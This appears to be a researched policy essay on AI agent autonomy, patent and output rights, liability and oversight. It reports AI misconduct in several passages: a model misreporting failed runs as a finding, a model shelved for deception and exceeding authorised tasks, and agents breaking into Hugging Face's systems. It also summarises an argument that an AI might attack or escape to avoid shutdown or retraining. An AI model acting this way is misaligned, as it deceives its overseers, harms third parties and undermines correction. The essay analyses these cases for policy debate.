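A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task in much less time. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for work that nobody checks. If b is 1, the same model succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 16 minutes. For a company that wants to leave a robotic laboratory unattended over a weekend, the 16-minute limit matters more than the 27-hour horizon.

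Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR has added longer and harder tasks since 2025, so the two endpoints aren't strictly comparable.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one skilled person differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true figure for the 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

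Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so early progress through that range was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with the time people need roughly as METR assumes. The growth since March 2025 is in that upper range, so this problem doesn't explain it.

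The choice of tasks matters more. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on measures that focus on programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have benefited as much. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

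### How much people let agents do

Users may give a model less freedom than it could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. After an instruction, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest one in a thousand of these turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived.

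The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic cautions against comparing this directly with turn length, because time horizon measures how hard a task is, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. It still concludes that models could work more independently than people allow.

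Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were still watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

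That is plausible, but many of the interruptions had little to do with safety. In about a third, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. Some kind of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

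In one group of actions, similar to those in the chemist's laboratory, agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals, or simulated doing so. Anthropic couldn't always tell which. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated these actions an average of 4.8 for risk, among the highest in the study, but only 2.9 for autonomy. People in these laboratories apparently still gave the agents fairly explicit instructions.

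Copyright probably had little influence on how closely Claude Code's users supervised it. Clicking "approve" doesn't make a user the code's author, so users lose no rights when they stop. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions by customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. So people have delegated the most work to agents in a field where they can easily test the results and can often profit without an exclusive right.

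### Mathematics without ownership

The law gives mathematics even less protection than software. Patent law treats a theorem as an abstract idea, so nobody can patent one, whether a person or a machine proved it. Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not the result. Companies have still paid for autonomous work in mathematics, so they don't fund such work only when they can own what it produces.

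On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven. In most cases it received only one prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Someone still chose the problems, but this is close to the autonomous end of the range from a chemist's assistant to a system working under a standing instruction.

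The work also cost little once the model existed. Most results took an average of about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI gave the manuscripts away, presumably because they advertised the model and might attract customers, investors and researchers. A drug company that gave away a molecule would also get some publicity, but it would still have to pay for clinical trials.

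It is also unusually safe to let AI do mathematics without people. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch, and the mistake seems to have harmed nobody. A robotic laboratory has no equivalent of a proof checker, and its owner can't undo the release of a toxic gas. People still have work to do with the mathematical results, though. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

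### What pays for autonomous systems

Developers earn money mainly by selling access to their models through subscriptions and usage fees. This income depends on how useful customers find the models, and only indirectly on whether customers can own the output. Customers evidently find coding agents useful. Anthropic reports in a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Investors have also been willing to pay for future growth. Anthropic had what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster IPO" in a year when American courts and agencies granted no general right to autonomous output.

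Customers often gain by saving labour. Epoch AI's staff used to make all its basic charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch now partly automates this work because Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch saves staff time whether or not others may copy the chart, just as the drug company in the worked example saves production costs under either legal rule.

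Developers also want to stay ahead of one another. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Newsroom America, the assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress, but METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

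If AI speeds up AI research this much, a better training method may be the most valuable thing an AI agent can discover for its developer. The developer can use the method in its own data centres while keeping it secret. In the earlier model, this means the method's value without exclusive rights, V0, is close to its value with them, Vp. An output right would therefore give a laboratory little extra reason to automate its own research, even though that automation could have large consequences for safety.

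A developer can also patent an AI system itself if people conceived it. In 2019 Google obtained a US patent on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, with its researchers as the inventors. De Rassenfosse and colleagues thought such patents might be enough to justify the expense of building an inventive system. But Google's rivals have built their own models with transformers, so the patent did not give it exclusive control of the technology. Such patents may also become harder to obtain as AI does more of the research, because a training method that an agent devised alone would have no human inventor. An output right would remove that obstacle, though companies might still prefer to keep their methods secret.

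A developer's income would depend most directly on output rights if it took a share in customers' discoveries, for example through the "IP-based agreements" with large organisations that OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI told the UK government that it claims no copyright in its models' output, but it could still acquire a share of a drug patent by contract.

The earlier molecule, worth 70 without exclusivity and 100 with it, illustrates how much such a deal depends on an output right. Suppose a developer charges 3 for the use of its system and also receives 5% of the molecule's value. An output right would raise its income from 6.5 to 8, an increase of 23%. If it charged only the fee, its income would stay at 3 unless the drug company paid a higher price or used the system more. OpenAI's financial interest in output rights therefore depends on how common these agreements become. Its public statements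 show that it has considered such agreements, but not that they bring in much money.

### Where companies still need people

In many jobs, the limited quality of AI output does more than patent law to keep people involved. Epoch AI tested this quality by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but according to Hong and colleagues, their work on every task would still have needed revision or rejection.

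One failure shows why someone has to check an AI's work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A laboratory agent that made the same kind of mistake could take missing readings from a broken gas sensor as proof that the air was clean.

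Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a second round met the standard on any task either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, despite being roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to use them as the only reviewers. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and the best score was 17 percentage points higher than the previous month's, if the two rounds are comparable.

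Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest a similar gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data with time horizons projected from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in converting between benchmarks, or requests that nobody could have completed, could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

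These limits affect what we can learn about the law from the past two years. If a chemist still has to fix the molecule a machine designs, the company will keep her with or without an output right. Once the machine no longer needs her help, the need to name a human inventor on the patent may become the main reason to employ her. An output right that would have changed little in 2025 could therefore lead more chemists to lose their jobs in 2028. Epoch's charts suggest how this could happen. People made them until a model was good enough, and then the work quickly moved to the model.

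### What an output right could still have added

The growth of autonomy since March 2025 is strong evidence that developers don't need output rights to build autonomous systems, at least for software and mathematics. It is also consistent with Hugging Face's view that the prospect of copyright in model output drives almost no innovation. But we can't tell whether output rights would have added to this growth, because there is no comparable group of developers who had them.

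Even a substantial effect could be hard to detect. Suppose an output right had made time horizons grow 10% faster, so that they doubled every 3.3 months instead of every 3.6. Over 20 months they would have grown about 69-fold instead of 47-fold, so a model could complete tasks nearly one and a half times as long as it could without the right. But the doubling time would have fallen by only about 9%, and ErnestScribbler's estimates varied by up to 10%.

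Some of the growth may also have occurred because companies expected a nominal human inventor to be enough to secure a patent. This matters less for coding agents than for drug discovery, where a company is more likely to need a patent. The data on agents in use come mostly from software, so we can't use them to estimate how many drug companies would automate faster if the law changed.

### The argument over pace

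People who worry about the rapid growth of AI autonomy disagree about what to restrict. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risk to them. They therefore oppose developing fully autonomous agents, regardless of who would own the output.

Anthropic agrees that people must be able to intervene but opposes laws that would make them approve every action. In its view, such laws would slow users down without necessarily making anyone safer, since experienced users often supervise in other ways. The company sells agents and would lose business if the law made them slower to use, but its objection has some support from the coding experiment described earlier, in which people confidently accepted code with hidden defects. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also acknowledges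 that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what a user wants.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a different kind of restriction on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggest setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. It would also be a poor guide to oversight, because a company could keep its model below the limit and still run a laboratory with nobody watching.

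*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability, and calls for institutions to adapt. The gap between what Claude Code could do and what users allowed it to do fits this argument. If it is right, an output right could matter more than the recent growth in capability suggests, because it would change an organisation's reasons to keep people even if it did nothing to improve the models.

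Companies can also slow down by enforcing their own standards. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. An agent that exceeds its authority is especially dangerous when unsupervised, so this standard addressed the risks of autonomy much more directly than a rule about inventors does.

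OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, whatever the model would have earned. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long for a replacement. A longer delay would have been a harder test of its commitment, particularly if a rival had released a better model. OpenAI had also set the standard itself and could lower it if waiting became too expensive.

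## Legal tools aimed at safety: liability, conditions and limits on rights

A company can drop its own safety standards more easily than it can ignore a law. Lawmakers could make developers pay for accidents, grant rights over AI output only to companies that supervise their AI systems, or refuse those rights where the danger is too great. Some scholars also propose rights for the AI systems themselves.

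### Charging for harm from autonomous machines

Liability law makes a company pay for accidents and lets it choose the cheapest way of preventing them, which might be employing a chemist or technician or using a better automatic check. In the earlier model, a company that paid for all the harm it caused kept its chemists even when it had an output right.

Under the usual rule, negligence, people pay for an accident only if they were careless. This works fairly well when a technician ignores an alarm, but badly when a robot picks the wrong reagent with nobody at the controls, because a robot's safety doesn't vary from day to day as a person's care does. It depends on how much research went into the robot's software, and a court can hardly tell whether the developer should have done another year of research.

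*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called "manufacturer residual liability". A negligent operator pays for the accident, and a negligent victim bears the loss. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. In the paper's model, expected harm is wzpL/r, where w and z measure how much the operator and the victim do, p is the chance of an accident given how careful they are, L is the loss, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Doubling r halves the expected harm. A manufacturer that must pay for this harm minimises r + wzpL/r, so it spends r = √(wzpL), which is also the best amount for society.

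Suppose wzpL is 400. The manufacturer spends 20 on research, and the expected harm is also 20. If the manufacturer were liable for only a quarter of the harm, it would spend 10 and the expected harm would be 40.

Careful operators pay nothing under this rule, so they may use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to respond by charging for each use, since robots can record how often they are used. A drug company would then pay a fee for each experiment, based on the risk to others. This would restrain the scale effect described earlier and encourage safer designs.

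The rule's effect on oversight is less clear. The model assumes an operator with some control, even if only through maintenance or watching for warnings, and excludes robots that need no operator. A drug company that leaves an AI agent running a laboratory unattended all weekend is close to that excluded case. If courts treat the lack of supervision as negligence, the company has a strong reason to staff the laboratory. If they decide that an autonomous system has no operator who could be negligent, the developer pays for any harm, and the drug company can save a technician's wages by leaving the laboratory unstaffed.

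The rule also gives developers a reason to want a human present to take the blame. A developer escapes liability if the operator was negligent, so it gains by writing instructions that demand more attention than anyone can give. Green similarly complains that human oversight moves blame onto front-line staff. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to build in equipment that records what operators do, in the hope of proving them careless, but those records would also help investigators find out whether anyone had been supervising.

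Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed a stricter rule for self-driving cars in 2020, under which damages go to the state. Suppose two cars collide and each owner suffers a loss of 10. If the owners compensate each other, the payments cancel out and each bears only 10, although their combined loss is 20. If each pays 10 to the state instead, each bears 20 and so has reason to prevent the whole loss. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue. Shavell's rule would also add little in the case of a laboratory that poisons its neighbours, because the neighbours did nothing to cause the accident and ordinary compensation already makes the laboratory pay for all the harm.

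Guerra and Pi (2024), in *Tort Law for Robots*, conclude that the best liability rule depends on how far the technology has developed, because the law must encourage customers to adopt safer machines as well as manufacturers to develop them. All these results come from models of the incentives a rule creates if courts apply it accurately and companies can pay damages, and neither condition is certain in practice.

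### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to sue over AI. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026), it now covers AI and other software, and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates while they still control the software.

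The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, but many countries are late in turning it into national law. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The delays matter because an EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so for a while a person injured by an AI product may have a stronger claim in Hungary than in Austria.

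Older products stay under the old rules. But a substantial modification or update can bring one under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Developers update AI systems so often that few are likely to stay under the old rules for long.

Proof is usually the hardest part of a claim against a software company, and the directive makes it considerably easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or caused the harm, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A developer that kept no record of what its agent did would struggle to rebut that presumption. In patent law, by contrast, thin records can protect a company whose named inventor did not actually make the invention.

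However, the victim's claim still requires a defect, or at least a presumed one. The directive is therefore narrower than manufacturer residual liability. Parisi's *Liability or no liability?* emphasises that, under residual liability, the manufacturer bears the remaining losses even when nothing malfunctioned. Most EU countries also let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer can't benefit from its own failure to run available tests. But it could protect the whole industry from liability for failures that no existing test detects, and these may be common in highly autonomous systems. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, as it has long done, while Germany retains the defence except for genetically engineered products.

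The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) also compensates only people, not companies, and it focuses on products that have reached the market, so it fits badly with an agent that does damage during a developer's own tests. Countries may fill some of these gaps. According to the directive's preamble, national law may impose liability on other grounds, such as strict liability for operators whose genetically engineered organisms cause damage. A country could presumably treat the operator of an autonomous laboratory the same way.

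### Agents that nobody was watching

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company, and several other services. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The known damage was slight, since the agents had apparently taken answers to a test of hacking ability. But OpenAI's oversight had failed for days even though the company claims no copyright in its models' output, so an output right was evidently not needed to produce that failure.

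Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, a category American courts already apply to work such as blasting with explosives, which stays dangerous however carefully people do it. Anyone who does such work must pay for the harm it causes, even without proof of negligence. The victim of an escaped agent would then need to show only whose agent it was and what it had done.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for companies that use advanced models as well as those that make them (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks,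 and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a replacement, and that one of them wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, responds that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Parts of the Act, including the duty of human oversight, do not apply yet.

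*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) raises several objections to strict liability. It might not work, and it could discourage developers from releasing models that anyone may download and modify, since they can't control what happens next. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for accidents in a drug company's laboratory may prefer to run the laboratory itself and keep the profits. An output right would give the developer more reason to do so, because it would own the molecules too.

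### Harm that the company can't pay for

Liability is a much weaker deterrent when an accident could cost more than the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It would therefore not spend $20 million on a safeguard that removed the danger entirely. Guerra and colleagues point out that liability has no effect on a company that has gone out of business, even though its machines may still be running. They suggest safety inspections for old robots, with the power to withdraw dangerous ones from use.

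The usual remedy is to require insurance. An insurer that would have to pay the $10 billion has a reason to check whether anyone is supervising the laboratory, and to charge more if no one is. But insurers set prices from past losses, and autonomous laboratories have had few. No insurer could cover the worst outcomes that people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, so for those, liability can only supplement rules that prevent them.

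An output right makes liability slightly more effective, because a company with valuable patents has more for a court to seize and so more to lose from an accident.

### Rights that carry responsibilities

Lawmakers could also use the reward itself to encourage care. Sun argues in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions* that the law should grant patent rights only to those who can bear the legal responsibilities that come with them. US inventors must tell the patent office everything they know that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent, and they can face a fine or prison if they deliberately lie in their oath. They may also be sued if a badly designed invention injures someone.

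An AI system can't swear an oath, go to prison or answer a lawyer's questions under examination. Sun therefore opposes recognising AI systems as inventors and, partly to protect the public domain, would leave their inventions free for everyone to use. If the law did recognise them, Sun would have courts look behind the system to the person or company that controls it and benefits from it, much as they sometimes look behind a company to reach its owners, so that a business couldn't blame its AI system.

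It may be difficult to identify the party that should be liable. The obvious one to sue is a company that uses an AI system to design a product and then sells it. But a powerful developer might insist on owning every patent its customers obtain with the system. Sun would let courts examine who actually exercised control. A simpler rule would make whoever claims the output right liable for the invention, so that a contract could not separate the profit from the risk.

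That rule has two weaknesses. The extra liability makes patents less attractive, so companies that can keep their inventions secret would do so, and the public would learn less about how they use AI. The liability also covers only the finished invention, so it would give a drug company no reason to watch the robots that made it.

### What a patent office could check

Legislators could instead grant a company an output right only if a qualified person had supervised the AI system and had been able to stop it. This would reward the technician's supervision, which doesn't count under the human-contribution rule, and no one would have to falsely claim to have had the idea.

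Even a small risk of losing the right might be enough to make a company take a precaution that it would otherwise skip because it doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. In the earlier example, a technician cost 5 and saved the company about 4 in expected harm, so the company didn't hire him. If going without him also carried a 4% chance of losing an output right worth 30, he would save the company another 1.2, for a total of about 5.2, and be worth hiring.

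A patent examiner works from documents and cannot verify that the technician was actually supervising the agent. The patent office could easily check, however, that the application names a responsible person, that the company has insurance, and that an independent inspector has certified the laboratory. An inspector who visits can test whether the stop button works and whether the agent can disable it. Since owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, the office could also ask for a current certificate at each renewal. The condition would then continue to apply after filing, when most of the dangerous work may take place.

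System logs would provide better evidence of what happened between visits, but the company produces them and could edit them. To make later changes detectable, the company could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. Even an accurate log might show only that somebody clicked "approve" 400 times in an hour. People in the oversight experiments often missed errors, so a patent office that counted approvals would encourage companies to appoint overseers in name only, where they might otherwise have named people who invented nothing as inventors.

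Courts could do some of the checking later. As Sun explains, if an applicant deliberately withholds important information from the USPTO, a court can hold the entire patent unenforceable. If applicants had to describe their oversight of the AI, a false description could have the same effect, and rivals would have a reason to look for one. But since *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), a challenger must prove specific intent to deceive, so carelessness would not be enough. Rivals would also concentrate on the most valuable patents, which are not necessarily those from the most dangerous laboratories.

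### Combining patents with the EU AI Act

Wang (2025), in *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity*, would leave more of this work to AI regulation. Wang thinks a country can justify either granting or refusing patents on inventions made largely by machine learning, as long as its patent law and its AI rules fit together. Wang sees a rough balance today between Europe and the US. European patent systems do little to enforce true inventorship, but inventors there may face compliance costs under AI law. US inventors face a higher patent threshold but no such costs.

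The EU AI Act, the most comprehensive law of this kind, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias), disregard that output and stop the system.

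The duty does not apply yet, so nobody can say how companies will respond. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. Amendments that came into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

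Wang sees the cost of complying as a way to encourage human involvement. Some systems in the high-risk fields are exempt from the main duties if they only perform a narrow or preparatory task, or improve work that a person has already finished, so an inventor who keeps control of the decisions might save money. Unlike the human-contribution rule, this incentive would not threaten inventors with the loss of a patent.

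The incentive is weak for the chemist's laboratory, however. Wang acknowledges that the Act doesn't classify inventing as high-risk, and that a trivial human contribution doesn't increase the risks the Act is meant to control. The Act also exempts AI systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research and development. A drug company's autonomous laboratory could therefore avoid the oversight duty, unless other rules on machinery or dangerous chemicals applied. To make the combination work, the EU would have to list autonomous laboratories as high-risk, or make compliance with Article 14 a condition of an output right even where the Act didn't apply.

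Wang also points out that private companies in the United States have no duty to disclose how they use AI to invent, although federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI use. Regulators could use a public record to decide which laboratories to visit, but the record alone would not make a laboratory safe.

### Refusing patents on atomic weapons

For security reasons, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, continuing a ban from 1946. An inventor can still patent something with other uses, such as a new alloy, but the patent gives no rights over its use in a weapon. Inventors can apply to the government for a payment instead, so the Act can reward an invention without granting an exclusive right.

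The patent ban didn't stop the development of nuclear weapons, and the American stockpile grew to tens of thousands by the 1960s. The government was the only lawful customer and paid for the research, so patents would have added little incentive. Secrecy rules and controls on nuclear material also restricted private work, and we can't separate their effect from that of the ban. The ban was probably meant mainly to stop private owners from controlling the technology. The government had filed secret patent applications on the bomb during the war for the same reason, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Patenting the Bomb* (2008).

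A similar exclusion could cover AI-designed pathogens or tools for breaking into computers, which an examiner can recognise from the description, as she can a bomb component. But she can't tell from the description of a molecule whether anybody supervised the system that devised it, so an exclusion based on poor oversight would face the same verification problem as a conditional right.

Withholding a patent also does not prohibit the work. It deters only those who need the patent, and someone designing a pathogen to hurt people doesn't. The TRIPS Agreement lets countries refuse patents to protect life and health, but only where they need to prevent the invention's commercial use. So if a government allowed a company to sell a useful drug, it could not easily refuse a patent on the grounds of how the company discovered it. It might have more freedom if its law treated such a drug as having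 no inventor, or if the output right lay outside patent law.

### Whether AI output counts as speech

Treating AI output as protected speech could also make safety rules harder to pass. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech because of its content. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that extending this protection to AI output would endanger many safety laws. For example, a rule that bars a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent depends on the content of the answer, so the government would have to meet a very demanding test to defend it.

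Salib argues that AI output is nobody's protected speech. The AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer built a system that can say almost anything, and doesn't intend or even know about any particular answer. The user who prompts the system doesn't write the answer.

The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. A federal judge in Florida declined to decide at that early stage that the output was speech, and let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. Whether output counts as speech affects liability because a successful speech defence could have ended the case before anyone examined the app's design. But the ruling was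 a preliminary decision by one trial judge, who also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

The main objection to Salib is based on the right to read and hear speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the Constitution protects people who want to read or hear something, whatever its source. Without such protection, a government could order chatbots not to criticise it and call the order a safety rule. A compromise would protect readers from such censorship but let the state restrict instructions for causing serious harm.

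Copyright in autonomous output would not automatically make it protected speech, because copyright law and free speech law apply different tests. It might still help a company argue that the output was its own expression, especially if the law named the company as author. A sui generis right that rewarded investment, like the EU's database right, would support that argument less. The issue hardly matters for the robotic laboratory, because a rule that somebody must be able to stop the robots restricts conduct rather than speech.

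### Rights for AI systems themselves

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make nearly the opposite kind of proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people would be safer if future AI systems that pursue their own goals had basic private rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

Their reasoning comes from game theory. Current law lets developers switch off or retrain a system whenever they like. A capable system whose goals conflicted with its developer's would therefore gain little by cooperating, and might do better to attack or escape before it was shut down or retrained. People who understood this would have reason to shut it down before it could act. Each side would act out of fear of the other, although both would prefer peace.

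Contracts could change this by giving both sides something to lose. Suppose a successful attack would bring an AI system a one-time gain of 10, while peaceful trade would bring it 2 a year. The system does better by trading if it expects the trade to last more than five years. Trade also makes it profitable for people to keep a promise not to harm the system. Without trade, that promise would be less effective because the system would have no reason to believe it.

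The argument depends on people having something worth buying. If AI systems could eventually do everything better and more cheaply, trade with people might bring them 0.5 a year, and the system in the example would need to expect 20 years of trade. A hostile system could also become more dangerous if it owned property, since it could pay for computers, laboratories and human helpers. Nobody has observed such a bargain, so the case rests entirely on assumptions about how future systems would reason.

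If an AI system could own property, it would at least have something to pay damages with. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability doesn't reach agents that have no owner, and suggests a kind of credit system for AI. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute and so has a stake in the idea, but the gap would be real if such agents became common. The danger, as Sun identifies, is that a company could move its riskiest work to a nominally independent agent with little money and leave victims with only the agent to sue.

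If AI systems could own property, they might also own what they invent. A drug company whose system invented a molecule would then have to buy it from the system or pay the system a share, which would make autonomous invention less profitable. Abbott's proposal would make it more profitable, because the company would own the patent.
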